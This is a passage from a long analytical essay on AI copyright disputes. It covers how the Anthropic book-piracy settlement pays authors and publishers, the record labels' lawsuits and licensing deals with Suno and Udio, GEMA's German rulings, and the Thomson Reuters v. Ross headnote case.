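| Per book, divided among 440,490 claimed works | $3,127 |
| The author's half | $1,564 |

Interest on the fund may add a little. An agent owed the customary 15% would get about $235 of the author's share. A self-published novelist, or one whose rights have reverted, gets the full $3,127, and two co-authors with a publisher get $782 each.

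The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website told claimants to expect the first instalment in the week of 23 November 2026, for books on which all claimants agreed. That instalment covers about 70% of the award, or $2,203.56 a book, so the novelist in the table would get $1,102 at first and roughly $460 later. The second instalment depends on Anthropic's last deposit of $450 million. The deposit was originally due by September 2027, but Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026 shortened the deadline to 30 days, according to the Authors Guild's guide *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*.

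For a book that sells for $15, the full award is about 200 times what Anthropic should have paid for a copy, which is much more than compensation for a lost sale. But it is a single payment, and $1,564 would not replace the income of a novelist who is losing readers to AI-written books.

### The publishers' half

Publishers have a claim because an exclusive licence makes them the legal owners of the rights it covers. An author who is owed royalties is legally the beneficial owner, and Alsup's class included both kinds of owner. He delayed his preliminary approval in early September 2025, partly because he had questions about how authors and publishers would divide the money, as Publishers Weekly (2025) reported. The lawyers then proposed an equal split as the default for trade and university press books. An author or publisher whose contract says otherwise can claim a different share, and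 a court-appointed special master settles any dispute they cannot resolve, with no right of appeal. Textbooks and other educational works have no default, so their authors' shares depend on their contracts.

Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad deals, called publishers the big winners. Bloomsbury, for example, had 14,087 titles on the list and stood to collect about $21 million at $1,500 per title. Many authors were angry that publishers were taking half the money when they had not written the books, and felt that piracy and AI training had hurt authors most. One complained that a publisher would get half the money for two of her books even though it had failed to register three others, so those three earned nothing.

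The Authors Guild, which represents writers, was much happier with the settlement. It says the default equal split reflects normal contract terms and speeds up claims, because nobody has to produce a contract if both sides accept it. In *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), the Guild stressed that the award per book was four times the $750 that courts most often grant, and that authors had kept their right to sue over Claude's output and over anything Anthropic did after 25 August 2025.

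Publishers as a group probably did not gain more than authors as a group. Under the default split for trade books, authors get half of the award if a publisher still holds rights and all of it if none does. Bloomsbury's $21 million looks lopsided because one company collects it, while thousands of writers share the matching $21 million. The equal split also looks reasonable as compensation for piracy, because when Anthropic pirated a book it could have bought new, the publisher normally lost more revenue than the author did. It looks much less fair to an author who sees the money as payment for training, because a publisher can sell other books if AI takes over a genre, while the author may have no other trade. News coverage encouraged that view. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) linked the payments to training Claude on pirated copies, though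 the only claims heading for trial concerned the pirated library.

Dividing the money has been messy. In September 2026, Hershberger (2026) reported in *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* that some publishers had wrongly claimed 100% of the award. The Authors Guild (2026) told writers to check the claims website for corrected figures.

### Claims, refusals and objections

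Rightsholders claimed 91.3% of the listed works, compared with about 10% in a typical class action. The rate was 54% in March 2026, eleven days before the deadline. The Authors Guild estimated that each claimed book would have received about $4,876 if claims had stopped there, because Anthropic gets none of the unclaimed money back. The Guild had urged authors to claim, which helped spread the money over many more books and lower the payment for each.

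Only 350 rightsholders validly opted out in time, with 1,802 works, or about 0.4% of the list. They gave up a safe $3,127 a book for the chance of a larger award in a suit of their own. At the top statutory rate, damages for all their works would total about $270 million. Writer Beware reports that 100 authors and publishers who opted out have since filed a group of joined lawsuits. Two of them, the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel and her nephew Jordi Castells, missed the deadline. Judge Martínez-Olguín let them opt out anyway because Castells had never received the notice and Esquivel, who speaks Spanish, could not understand it and then had a stroke. The judge refused the entertainment lawyer Donald Passman, who asked to opt out more than four months late, after the administrator had mailed three notices to his address.

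The court also received 54 objections or comments. The most common complaint was that $3,000 was too little when the law allowed $150,000. The judge replied that a loss at trial would have left authors with nothing, and that a verdict of several billion dollars might not have survived appeal. Other objectors wanted Anthropic to delete its models, credit its sources, join a licensing scheme or stop training on scanned books. The judge ruled that these demands went beyond what the settlement could provide. She also declined one author's request to force a trial.

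In August, three law firms outside the class counsel filed two appeals over their exclusion from the fees. At the end of that month, a class member also appealed, objecting to the size of the awards and the exclusion of unregistered books. The administrator still kept planning for the November payments.

### The books that earned nothing

To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and a US copyright registration. The owner had to register the book within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Alsup limited the class to registered books because statutory damages depend on registration, and because the records let the court establish who owned each book's copyright. The class excluded the whole Books3 collection because its files contained too little information to identify many of the titles.

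These rules hurt foreign and self-published writers most. An Italian publisher whose books are on sale only in Italy has little reason to register them in the US. Eight Italian publishing houses asked Martínez-Olguín to widen the list, and she ruled that they had no standing to object because they were not in the class. The class lawyers had argued in their *Proposed Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) that nobody was excluded, since any author or publisher can register a work. That is true, but few foreign authors could have guessed in 2021 that a US registration would be worth $3,000.

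Owners of unlisted books can still sue Anthropic. Authors Alliance expects the order to prompt more individual suits, in addition to those already brought by the journalist John Carreyrou and the publisher of *Chicken Soup for the Soul*. But an owner who did not register the copyright in time must prove either actual losses or Anthropic's profits from the infringement. The loss might be no more than the price of one copy, so few lawyers would take such a case.

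Some authors lost awards because their publisher failed to register the book. Many contracts require the publisher to register it, and the Authors Guild says authors whose contracts did may have a claim for breach. Macmillan has offered to fully compensate its authors for awards they lost this way, and the Guild hopes other publishers will do the same.

Authors whose books Anthropic had only bought and scanned also received nothing, because Alsup had ruled that this copying was lawful. Many of the self-published novelists who have lost sales to AI-written books probably got nothing either, because they had not registered their copyright or had published after July 2022, too late for Anthropic's downloads.

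### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic had to destroy the files it had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi and any copies made from them. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* gives the deadline as 30 days after final judgment, with written certification. The company did not have to destroy or retrain any model. It stated in the settlement that no part of those two collections was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained several models on parts of the pirated collections. Both statements can be true if the company never released those models commercially. The assurance also doesn't mention Books3.

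Anthropic also kept its scanned books. The settlement gave it no licence for future training, but after Alsup's ruling it had little reason to want one. However, the Authors Guild notes that the finding on training binds only the three named authors, since Alsup certified the wider class only for the piracy claims. Because the parties settled, no appeals court has reviewed his reasoning. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that Anthropic still relies on fair use and listed copyright liability as a risk in its October 2026 prospectus.

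If Alsup is right about scanning, developers have a cheap and lawful substitute for piracy. Suppose a second-hand book costs $5 and scanning it costs another $5. All 482,460 works on the list would cost less than $5 million, about 0.3% of the settlement, and even seven million books would cost only $70 million. Authors would earn nothing from the second-hand copies and an ordinary royalty on any new ones. A developer could therefore build the same model from the same books while paying writers almost nothing and giving them no say. Mike Masnick made a similar point in Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025), though he welcomed the decision as great news for generative AI in general, if costly for Anthropic. Developers cannot use this method for web pages or for ebooks that never appeared in print.

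The payment also did not hold Anthropic back for long. It was a large sum in 2025, more than a year's revenue if Anthropic's actual revenue was close to the minimum stated in Alsup's order. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Anthropic had taken in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of the year, and had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. The settlement equals about 1.1% of that cash and less than 0.2% of the computing commitments.

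Statutory damages depend on the number of works infringed, not on the infringer's size, so a start-up or university laboratory that had downloaded the same two libraries could face the same bill. Anthropic could pay $3,000 a book because investors expected the company to become enormously valuable. A developer without such investors would probably have gone bankrupt, and the authors whose books it had copied would have collected very little.

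## Record labels, Suno and Udio: from lawsuits to licensed music generators

Developers who want to license recorded music can negotiate with three companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, which control most of the hits, whereas Meta found nobody who could negotiate licences for novelists as a group. In June 2024 all three companies sued Suno and Udio, start-ups whose software turns a short written description into a finished song with vocals. By December 2026 Universal and Warner had settled with Udio, and Warner had settled with Suno. Universal was still suing Suno, and Sony was still suing both.

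### Two copyrights in every song

Songwriters and their publishers usually own the copyright in a composition, while a label usually owns the copyright in the recording. The three labels sued over recordings. Publishers and collecting societies have since sued Suno over compositions.

The labels' first case against Suno, in federal court in Boston, covers 560 recordings. According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno admits that it built its models from millions of recordings and took audio from YouTube. Its main defence is fair use, and it also accuses the labels of misusing their copyrights.

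How Suno got the audio may matter as much as the training. It used YT-DLP, a free program that saves YouTube videos as files. In August 2026 the labels added a claim that this bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading. US law treats such bypassing separately from infringement, so Suno could win on training and still owe money for how it collected the songs, much as Anthropic did for its pirated library.

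Universal and Sony filed a second suit on 18 September over another 60,202 recordings. At the maximum of $150,000 per recording for wilful infringement, the damages would come to about $9 billion. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion in June, and that by February it was earning over $300 million a year. The claim about YouTube's protection is worth much less. The publisher Reservoir, which sued Suno in October over 1,050 compositions, made a similar claim and put it at $2.6 million, or $2,500 a work, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026). At the same rate, the claim for 60,202 recordings would be about $150 million.

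Suno has asked the judge to pause the second suit until he rules on fair use in the first. The motions that could decide the first case are due on 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), so a ruling is unlikely before the second half of that year. Suno told the court that the ruling may also settle whether the labels' market dilution theory holds. The theory fits Suno better than it fitted Meta, because Suno's purpose is to make songs.

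Sony filed another suit in New York in July, evidently against Udio, over thousands of recordings after it failed to get its first suit expanded (Law360, *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*).

### What the labels agreed to

When Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, Udio stopped users from downloading the songs they made, which keeps the songs on its service. Warner settled with Udio in November. The licensed platform Udio is building with Universal was still in development in September 2026, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026).

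Suno settled with Warner in November 2025 and bought Warner's concert-listings service, Songkick, at about the same time. It then signed licensing deals with the music company BMG and, on 8 September 2026, with Believe, which distributes independent artists. The next day it launched a new family of models, v6, and retired all the old ones. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) reports that Suno trained v6 from scratch on licensed material and on users' choices between two versions of a song. Suno says it used nothing from Universal or Sony.

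| Deal | Income for artists | Artists' consent | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Warner with Udio | Promised from licensed services still to come | Artists choose whether to take part | None |
| Warner, BMG and Believe with Suno | A share of Suno's revenue, which the labels divide | Labels supplied the recordings; artists can opt in to later products | Monthly caps |
| Universal with ElevenLabs, an AI audio company | "Fair" compensation for those who join | Only artists who opt in | No terms announced |

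The companies have not disclosed the settlement payments, the labels' percentages or whether any label received shares. It is also not public which artists, if any, agreed to the training of v6. According to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Warner, BMG, and Believe Partnerships* (2026), Warner selected the recordings it supplied, and the artists' own choice applies to future products.

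Download caps are the most concrete change so far. Warner and Suno announced in 2025 that caps would come, and Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* set them from 3 September 2026. A free user gets seven downloads in total. Pro subscribers, who pay $8 to $10 a month, get 20 a month, and Premier subscribers, who pay $24 to $30, get 60. Neither paid plan had a limit before, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. Suno said the caps would make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music".

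The licences have also become evidence in court. Reservoir argues that by paying Warner, BMG and Believe, Suno has effectively admitted that a market for training licences exists. Sag and Chhabria considered it circular to count lost licence fees as harm, but that objection is harder to make for a company that already pays some owners. Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, has said the partnerships are about building new products with the industry, and that it is wrong to think of them as a way of acquiring training data. That may be true, but it would also help Suno's fair use defence.

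### Musicians against Suno, and against their labels

Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff that artists and songwriters would share in revenue from Suno's more than two million subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). How much one musician would get is hard to estimate because the percentages are secret. To use invented ones, if Suno paid its partners 20% of $300 million a year and they passed on half, artists would get $30 million, or $300 each if 100,000 of them shared it equally. An equal division is unlikely, and a record contract may also let the label keep an artist's royalties until they cover the artist's advance.

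Musicians have no public formula for splitting AI settlement money with their labels, whereas authors in the Anthropic settlement could look up the default split with their publishers. The American Federation of Musicians, a union of instrumentalists, sued Warner and Universal in June 2026 over their AI settlement money, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

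Other groups object to the generator itself. The Music Artists Coalition, the Artist Rights Alliance and several others published an open letter called "Say No To Suno". ChatAI's *Suno Hits 2 Million Subscribers Amid AI Music Boom* reports that they accused Suno of "hijacking" the world's music and of flooding streaming services with songs that dilute real artists' royalties. A licence from Warner addresses the first complaint for Warner's recordings, but it doesn't address the dilution of royalties.

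Independent musicians have the least to gain from the deals, because artists who don't release through one of Suno's partners get no share of the revenue. Some have brought their own lawsuit, which prominent lawyers joined in the same week that Suno offered independent artists cash grants (Houghton, 2026, *Suno Offers Cash As Formidable Lawyer Joins Artists' Lawsuit*). The grants range from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands, but recipients may not publicly criticise Suno afterwards, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Faces Legal Battle and Industry Backlash While Launching Restrictive Artist Incubator* (2026).

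In September the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists filed a proposed class action accusing Suno of exploiting their names and likenesses without consent. Such claims could matter to musicians who don't own their recordings, because owning the copyright doesn't by itself give a label the rights to a performer's name and likeness.

### GEMA and a more direct route to songwriters

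GEMA, the German collecting society, licenses compositions on behalf of songwriters and music publishers and pays them under its own distribution rules. A songwriter's share does not pass through a record label, so a label cannot withhold it to recoup an advance. GEMA won lawsuits in the Munich Regional Court against OpenAI, over song lyrics, in November 2025 and against Suno on 31 July 2026.

The Suno case concerned six songs, among them "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". The court found that Suno had infringed in four ways, which The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) sets out:

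- It copied the songs in the United States to train its models.
- The models had memorised the songs, which made them copies in Germany too.
- It made those models available to the public.
- Some of the output reproduced the songs.

The German judges had to apply American law to decide the first point, and they spent some 30 pages on fair use. They found that Suno had no lawful access to the songs because it had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions. On the second point, they compared the model to an MP3 file, which also discards part of the original and still counts as a copy.

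The finding on memorisation weakens the objection that developers can escape a strict copyright law by training abroad. If the model itself contains a copy of a song, offering the model in Germany can infringe copyright even if it was trained elsewhere. But this argument applies only to songs that someone can extract from the model, and that may not be possible for most of the millions of recordings that Suno used.

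GEMA's members may wait a long time for any money. The German music site laut.de explained in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that Suno must disclose information about its profits, that damages are still undecided and that the judgment is not final. The ruling against OpenAI is under appeal. Less than six weeks after it lost, Suno retired the models it had been using, so the ban may affect its current product very little. Collecting societies in Denmark and Canada have brought similar cases.

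A collecting society gives songwriters a better claim to licensing money than a label's private contract does, but little more say over how their work is used. Members of GEMA, the German collecting society, hand it their rights to manage, and German law requires it to license anyone who asks, on reasonable terms. GEMA represents people who write songs, so a session guitarist who only played on the recording would get nothing from it.

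### How much AI music people listen to

Deezer, a French streaming service, runs its own detector for AI-generated music. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, up from about 60,000 earlier in the year. On peak days, they make up more than half of all new music. But they account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025.

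If the 85% figure still holds, genuine listening to AI music accounts for 0.15% to 0.45% of Deezer's streams. Streaming services generally divide the royalty pool by share of plays, so this listening would earn AI tracks €1.50 to €4.50 of every €1,000 in royalties. They would earn €10 to €30 if Deezer also paid for fake streams, but it excludes those it detects. For now, fraud seems to be the main threat to musicians' streaming income, and a licence to train a model doesn't prevent it.

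Deezer's numbers probably understate what happens on other services, because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) found that of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October, 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. A single track was enough to be counted, but 74% of streaming users in the accompanying survey believed they had none. Deezer also sells its detector to other companies, which gives it a reason to stress the size of the problem.

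A study for CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, forecast that AI would put nearly a quarter of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. Nothing in Deezer's figures comes close to that yet. But streams are a poor measure of the total loss because they don't include lost commissions, such as those of a composer whose advertising clients now generate their music with AI.

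Streaming services have done more than the licences to protect the royalty pool. In July 2026 Deezer began deleting AI tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for six months. On 4 December YouTube announced that it was excluding fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts (Boles, 2026, *Suno Backs YouTube AI Payout Cut, Plans Human Badge*). These rules apply whether or not the AI developer had a licence, and musicians can benefit from them without winning a lawsuit.

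### Does a licensed generator compete any less?

Many musicians who back the labels' lawsuits want to stop software from replacing them. Whether the developer paid for its training data makes no difference to that goal. A café owner who plays AI songs to avoid paying for human ones will be just as willing to use v6 as the model it replaced, and Suno says v6 is better. A label that receives a share of Suno's revenue also gains when more people subscribe, even if some of its artists lose work as a result.

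Suno's latest model, v6, is a fair test of how much a veto can achieve, because two of the three biggest record companies refused to license their music and Suno launched a better generator anyway. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports the labels' argument that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music. The preference data does raise a question here, because before September users were choosing between songs made by the older models. Whether the veto was ineffective, as Suno's account implies, or ignored, as the labels claim, musicians face the same competitor, at least until a court orders something stronger than damages.

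Supporters of licensing can answer that without it, musicians give no consent, earn no income and get no limits on the product. This argument is weakest on consent, at least for Suno, because the labels decided which recordings to supply. Universal's deal with ElevenLabs is better because it covers only artists who opt in, but that platform makes remixes and mashups of their songs, and ElevenLabs will keep running its existing music generator separately. Some income is better than none, but nobody outside the companies can say how much there is.

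Limits on the product are the best part of the answer, because they can reduce competition directly. But Suno's caps are generous. If all two million of its subscribers had Pro, the cheaper plan, they could download 40 million songs a month. That is about 1.3 million a day, roughly 15 times the number of AI tracks that reach Deezer. The caps do raise costs for anyone who exports songs in bulk, since downloading 1,000 a month would now take 50 Pro accounts and cost at least $400. However, *Suno Download Limits*, published by the rival music generator Mubert, notes that Premier subscribers, who pay at most $30 a month, can download without limit from Suno Studio, the editing program included in their plan.

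Udio's ban on downloads protects more people. Producers who cannot download a song from Udio cannot easily use it in an advert or a game, so composers who write for adverts and games face less competition from Udio than before the settlements. Producers can still download songs from Suno, though, and one download is enough for a jingle. Download bans protect these composers only if every good generator has one, and the labels can demand them only from developers that need their music or fear their lawsuits.

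The lawsuits changed what the two companies sell, and they made Suno retire its old models and train new ones. There is little sign that they slowed Suno down. More than 100 million people have used Suno, and it raised new money in June 2026 while Universal and Sony were still suing it. Most of the limits the labels have won so far restrict where AI songs can be distributed, which protects streaming royalties, the labels' main source of income. Composers of advertising music had no part in those negotiations.

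## Thomson Reuters v. Ross: a publisher against a start-up

Universal and Sony refused to license their music for Suno's new models, and Suno launched them anyway. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that wanted to compete with the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, also failed to get a licence. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and Ross closed in 2021. In September 2026 it lost the first US appeals court ruling on AI training. The case is a good test of the claim that copyright protects established content owners from new rivals.

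### A search engine that learned from Westlaw

Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's online research service, publishes court opinions with headnotes above them. Clicking on a headnote takes the reader to the passage it summarises. According to the appeals court's opinion, by Judge Montgomery-Reeves, Ross grew out of an IBM competition that three computer science students at the University of Toronto had entered. They wanted to let lawyers ask a question in plain language and get back the relevant passages from court opinions. Ross had about ten million opinions, which anyone may copy, but it needed examples to teach its software what a good answer looked like.

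Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence because Ross was a competitor, the ABA Journal reported. Ross then turned to LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the drafters graded great, good, topical or irrelevant. To save time, they turned thousands of Westlaw's headnotes into questions. In an invented example, the headnote "A landlord must return a deposit within thirty days" would become "Must a landlord return a deposit within thirty days?" The "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's software learned from these memos which kinds of passage answer which kinds of question.

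Ross's answers were quotations from judges, and its customers never saw a headnote. Its advertisements compared it with Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters later argued that Ross had sold a cheaper replacement for Westlaw, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. But Montgomery-Reeves writes that Ross advertised prices "in line with" Westlaw's, so the firms that switched may have cared more about the search than the price.

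When Ross shut down, it blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). No judge had yet ruled on whether its copying was fair use.

### Why the headnotes were protected

Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, declined in 2023 to decide the fair use question without a jury. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes. He had started with 2,830 headnotes examined by one of Ross's own experts, who said the memo questions closely resembled them but differed significantly from the court opinions. Bibas compared the texts himself and kept those headnotes for which no reasonable juror could deny the copying.

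That is about 0.008% of Westlaw's headnotes. In its petition for an appeal, ROSS Intelligence (2025) said it had used 0.076% of more than 28 million headnotes, which would be at least 21,000.

Copyright doesn't cover a judge's words, and Ross argued that it doesn't cover short restatements of them either. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, disagreed and held that the headnotes had the minimal "creative spark" that copyright requires. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) explains that the editors had to choose which legal issue each headnote would cover, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to state the point accurately and briefly.

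Thomson Reuters told its editors to put accuracy first, to generally follow the court's language and to keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible. These instructions give Ross's argument some support because they leave little room for creativity. They also raise the question of merger. Under this doctrine, nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways, because that would mean owning the idea. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says the court got merger wrong.

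The objection is strong for headnotes in general, but weaker for these 2,243. Bibas had chosen them because their wording was so unlike the judge's, so there were at least two ways to state each point, and Ross's drafters could have used the judge's version for free. Merger matters more for a future rival that writes its own summaries. Two editors who condense the same ruling into thirty words may well produce similar sentences. The second editor has not infringed if she never looked at the first editor's summary, but her employer may have to prove that in court.

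### How the fair use factors came out

Bibas found that two of the four fair use factors favoured Thomson Reuters and two favoured Ross (Debevoise, *An Early Win for Copyright Owners in AI Cases*, 2025).

| Factor | Favoured | Bibas's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Thomson Reuters | Ross used the headnotes commercially, to build a competing research tool |
| Nature of the work | Ross | Headnotes are not very creative |
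| Amount used | Ross | The public never got access to the headnotes through Ross |
| Effect on the market | Thomson Reuters | Ross meant to replace Westlaw and could also hurt sales of headnotes as training data |

He gave the first and fourth factors the most weight, so Thomson Reuters won. The appeal judges also focused on those two factors at the June 2026 hearing, according to LawNext's *At 3rd Circuit, Judges Press ROSS and Thomson Reuters on Fair Use* (2026).

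On the first factor, the Third Circuit accepted that training software was arguably a slightly different use from showing headnotes to lawyers. But it saw training as an intermediate step towards a product that did what Westlaw does, and called the use "minimally transformative at best". Accolade had also copied Sega's code as an intermediate step towards competing products and won, but it needed that code, whereas Ross could read the law in the opinions it already had.

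Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, found it puzzling that Bibas did not consider the use transformative. Ross's use seems close to an ideal case of what Sag calls non-expressive use, since no customer read the headnotes. If that isn't enough to make a use transformative, the purpose of the finished product matters more than how the machine uses the text.

The fourth factor depended on which market counts. In its opening brief, Ross argued that it had harmed no market for headnotes. But Thomson Reuters sells headnotes only as part of Westlaw subscriptions, and Ross wanted those subscribers. Losing them clearly harms a business, but it is less clear that the headnotes' wording caused the harm. A firm that switched to Ross gave up access to headnotes and got none in return. In that respect the loss is like market dilution, except that it came from one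 rival product rather than many.

Bibas also counted harm to a potential market for headnotes as AI training data. Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor* notes that he did so because Ross, which had to prove fair use, had not shown that no such market could exist. This seems hard on Ross, because Thomson Reuters had refused to sell it a licence. Thomson Reuters (2025) argued on appeal that the copying had inhibited licensing of Westlaw's content and that Ross had acted in bad faith. The bad-faith argument is weak if it rests on the refusal, since the Supreme Court said in a 1994 case about a rap parody that being refused permission does not count against fair use. The licensing argument is stronger, because a company that won't license its work to a direct competitor may still license it to others, and free copying would lower the price it could charge.

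The appeals court upheld Bibas's order without necessarily endorsing every reason he gave. Montgomery-Reeves began her opinion with a simpler reason, that Ross had used the headnotes for a "highly similar purpose" and wanted to be a direct competitor. A court can reach that conclusion without deciding whether lost training licences count as harm, which the U.S. Copyright Office and Chhabria disagree about.

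### Why the court set generative AI apart

Ross's lawyer told the judges that the ruling against it called into question "the core technology of the AI revolution". Montgomery-Reeves replied that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She pointed out that Ross's software created no new expression and only returned passages that judges had already written. Thomson Reuters had asked for a narrow ruling. It wrote in its brief, "This is not a generative AI case", according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. Thomson Reuters also develops AI products, so it had its own reason to be careful.

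Rightsholders still hope to use the decision against generative AI. The title of Madigan (2026) sums up their view: *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expected litigants to test the ruling's reach almost immediately.

The threat to a developer probably depends on how closely its product matches the works it copied. Meta benefited because Llama serves a different purpose from the novels it was trained on. Ross's software had a single function, which was the same as Westlaw's. Suno is closer to Ross, because it was trained on songs and makes songs. A general chatbot is further away, even though it can write a novel and Ross's software could not write anything. The decision could therefore be worse for small companies with specialised products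 than for the developers of the largest general models.

The decision binds only the federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. The cases against Meta, Anthropic, Suno and Udio are all elsewhere, so judges there may follow the reasoning but don't have to. Ross may get another hearing. In October 2026 it told the court it would ask for one, according to MediaPost's *AI Company Plans To Seek New Hearing In Copyright Fight* (2026).

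### The start-up that won

In April 2026, five months before it ruled against Ross, the Third Circuit accepted the fair use defence of another young company accused of copying from an established publisher. The company, UpCodes, runs a website that helps builders and architects look up building codes. The American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM) writes technical standards, for example on how to test building materials, and governments make some of them binding by referring to them in these codes. UpCodes had posted such standards without ASTM's permission.

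The decision looked so relevant that the Third Circuit (2026) ordered Ross and Thomson Reuters to file extra briefs about it. Ross's lawyer began the June hearing by saying the decision required the judges to "summarily reverse" Bibas, according to the Third Circuit's transcript.

UpCodes needed ASTM's words to tell people what the law was, because a builder has to comply with the standard as ASTM wrote it, not with a paraphrase. Ross used Westlaw's words to save work. Headnotes aren't binding, and a lawyer can find the same rule in the opinion, which a judge would prefer that she cite. If the amount of copying were the only consideration, Ross would have the better case, since it showed its customers none of Westlaw's text, while UpCodes showed ASTM's to the public.

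In these two decisions, the court let one newcomer copy a private organisation's text where that text had become law, and stopped another from copying private commentary on the law. That makes it hard to say that the court simply favours established owners. The distinction between law and commentary is useful to companies that want to build legal AI, since most of what they need is statutes, court opinions and binding standards.

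### Did copyright protect Thomson Reuters from competition?

Several other competitors of Thomson Reuters thought the ruling threatened them too, and supported Ross in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025), which disputed the headnotes' originality, invoked the merger doctrine and defended the copying as fair use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025) filed another brief for Ross with two library associations, the Internet Archive, Public Knowledge and Public.Resource.Org, which publishes legal materials online.

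Some facts support their side. The law belongs to everyone, but Westlaw and its main rival, LexisNexis, have long dominated the business of searching it. Thomson Reuters's subsidiary West has published court opinions since the nineteenth century, and no newcomer can quickly match its 28 million headnotes. At half an hour each, writing them would take about 7,000 years of full-time work. Thomson Reuters also used its headnotes to train its own AI search function, WestSearch Plus. Copyright allowed it to refuse Ross a licence at any price, and the refusal kept valuable training data from a company that wanted to build a similar tool.

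However, Ross needed only about 25,000 questions with graded answers, not 28 million headnotes, and it was already paying people to prepare those questions and answers. Bibas observed that Ross could have created the material itself or hired LegalEase to create it without infringing. If each memo had taken an extra half-hour without Westlaw, the added work would have come to 12,500 hours, or $500,000 at $40 an hour. This is a lot for a young company, but almost certainly less than the cost of defending a lawsuit for six years. A start-up could now do the same job for much less by having a language model draft the questions from the opinions.

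Thomson Reuters also has a claim to fair treatment, because it paid for the headnotes and Ross used them to take its customers. But copyright does not exist to reward the editors' labour. In 1991 the Supreme Court refused copyright protection to the white pages of a telephone directory, holding that protection depends on originality rather than effort or expense. Thomson Reuters has a better argument from incentives, since it would have less reason to pay for new headnotes if every rival could train on them for free. It warned the appeals court that widespread copying like Ross's would harm the market for Westlaw. The effect might be modest, since lawyers would still subscribe to read headnotes that no rival could display.

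Ross's use of Westlaw's text was therefore a shortcut, and the ruling leaves rivals a practical way to compete without copying it. The cost of the lawsuit is a more serious barrier. Ross closed in 2021, and two years later Bibas still thought a jury might accept its defence. A win in September 2026 would have come five years too late to save the business. US courts can make a losing copyright owner pay the winner's legal fees, but a start-up has to survive until then. Suno has survived its lawsuits because investors kept funding it. An owner with a weak claim could also use legal costs to bankrupt a small rival, even one that had written its own summaries.

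Copyright helped an established company against a newcomer here, but mostly through the expense and delay of litigation. Whether licence costs favour the largest AI developers is a separate question, because Thomson Reuters offered Ross no licence.

### The people who wrote the headnotes

Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025) reported that Thomson Reuters stressed in the litigation that "attorney editors" create Westlaw's content. But the editors are employees and own none of that content, so they had no right to refuse when Thomson Reuters trained WestSearch Plus on their work, and copyright gives them no share of any damages.

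The ruling protects Thomson Reuters's editors indirectly at most. Subscriptions pay their salaries, and if Ross had taken enough subscribers, the company might have hired fewer editors. But copyright law doesn't require the company to spend the revenue it protects on editors. Thomson Reuters could use its own AI to draft headnotes and dismiss the editors whose work trained it, and they would have no copyright claim. An employment contract or a union agreement could prevent such dismissals.

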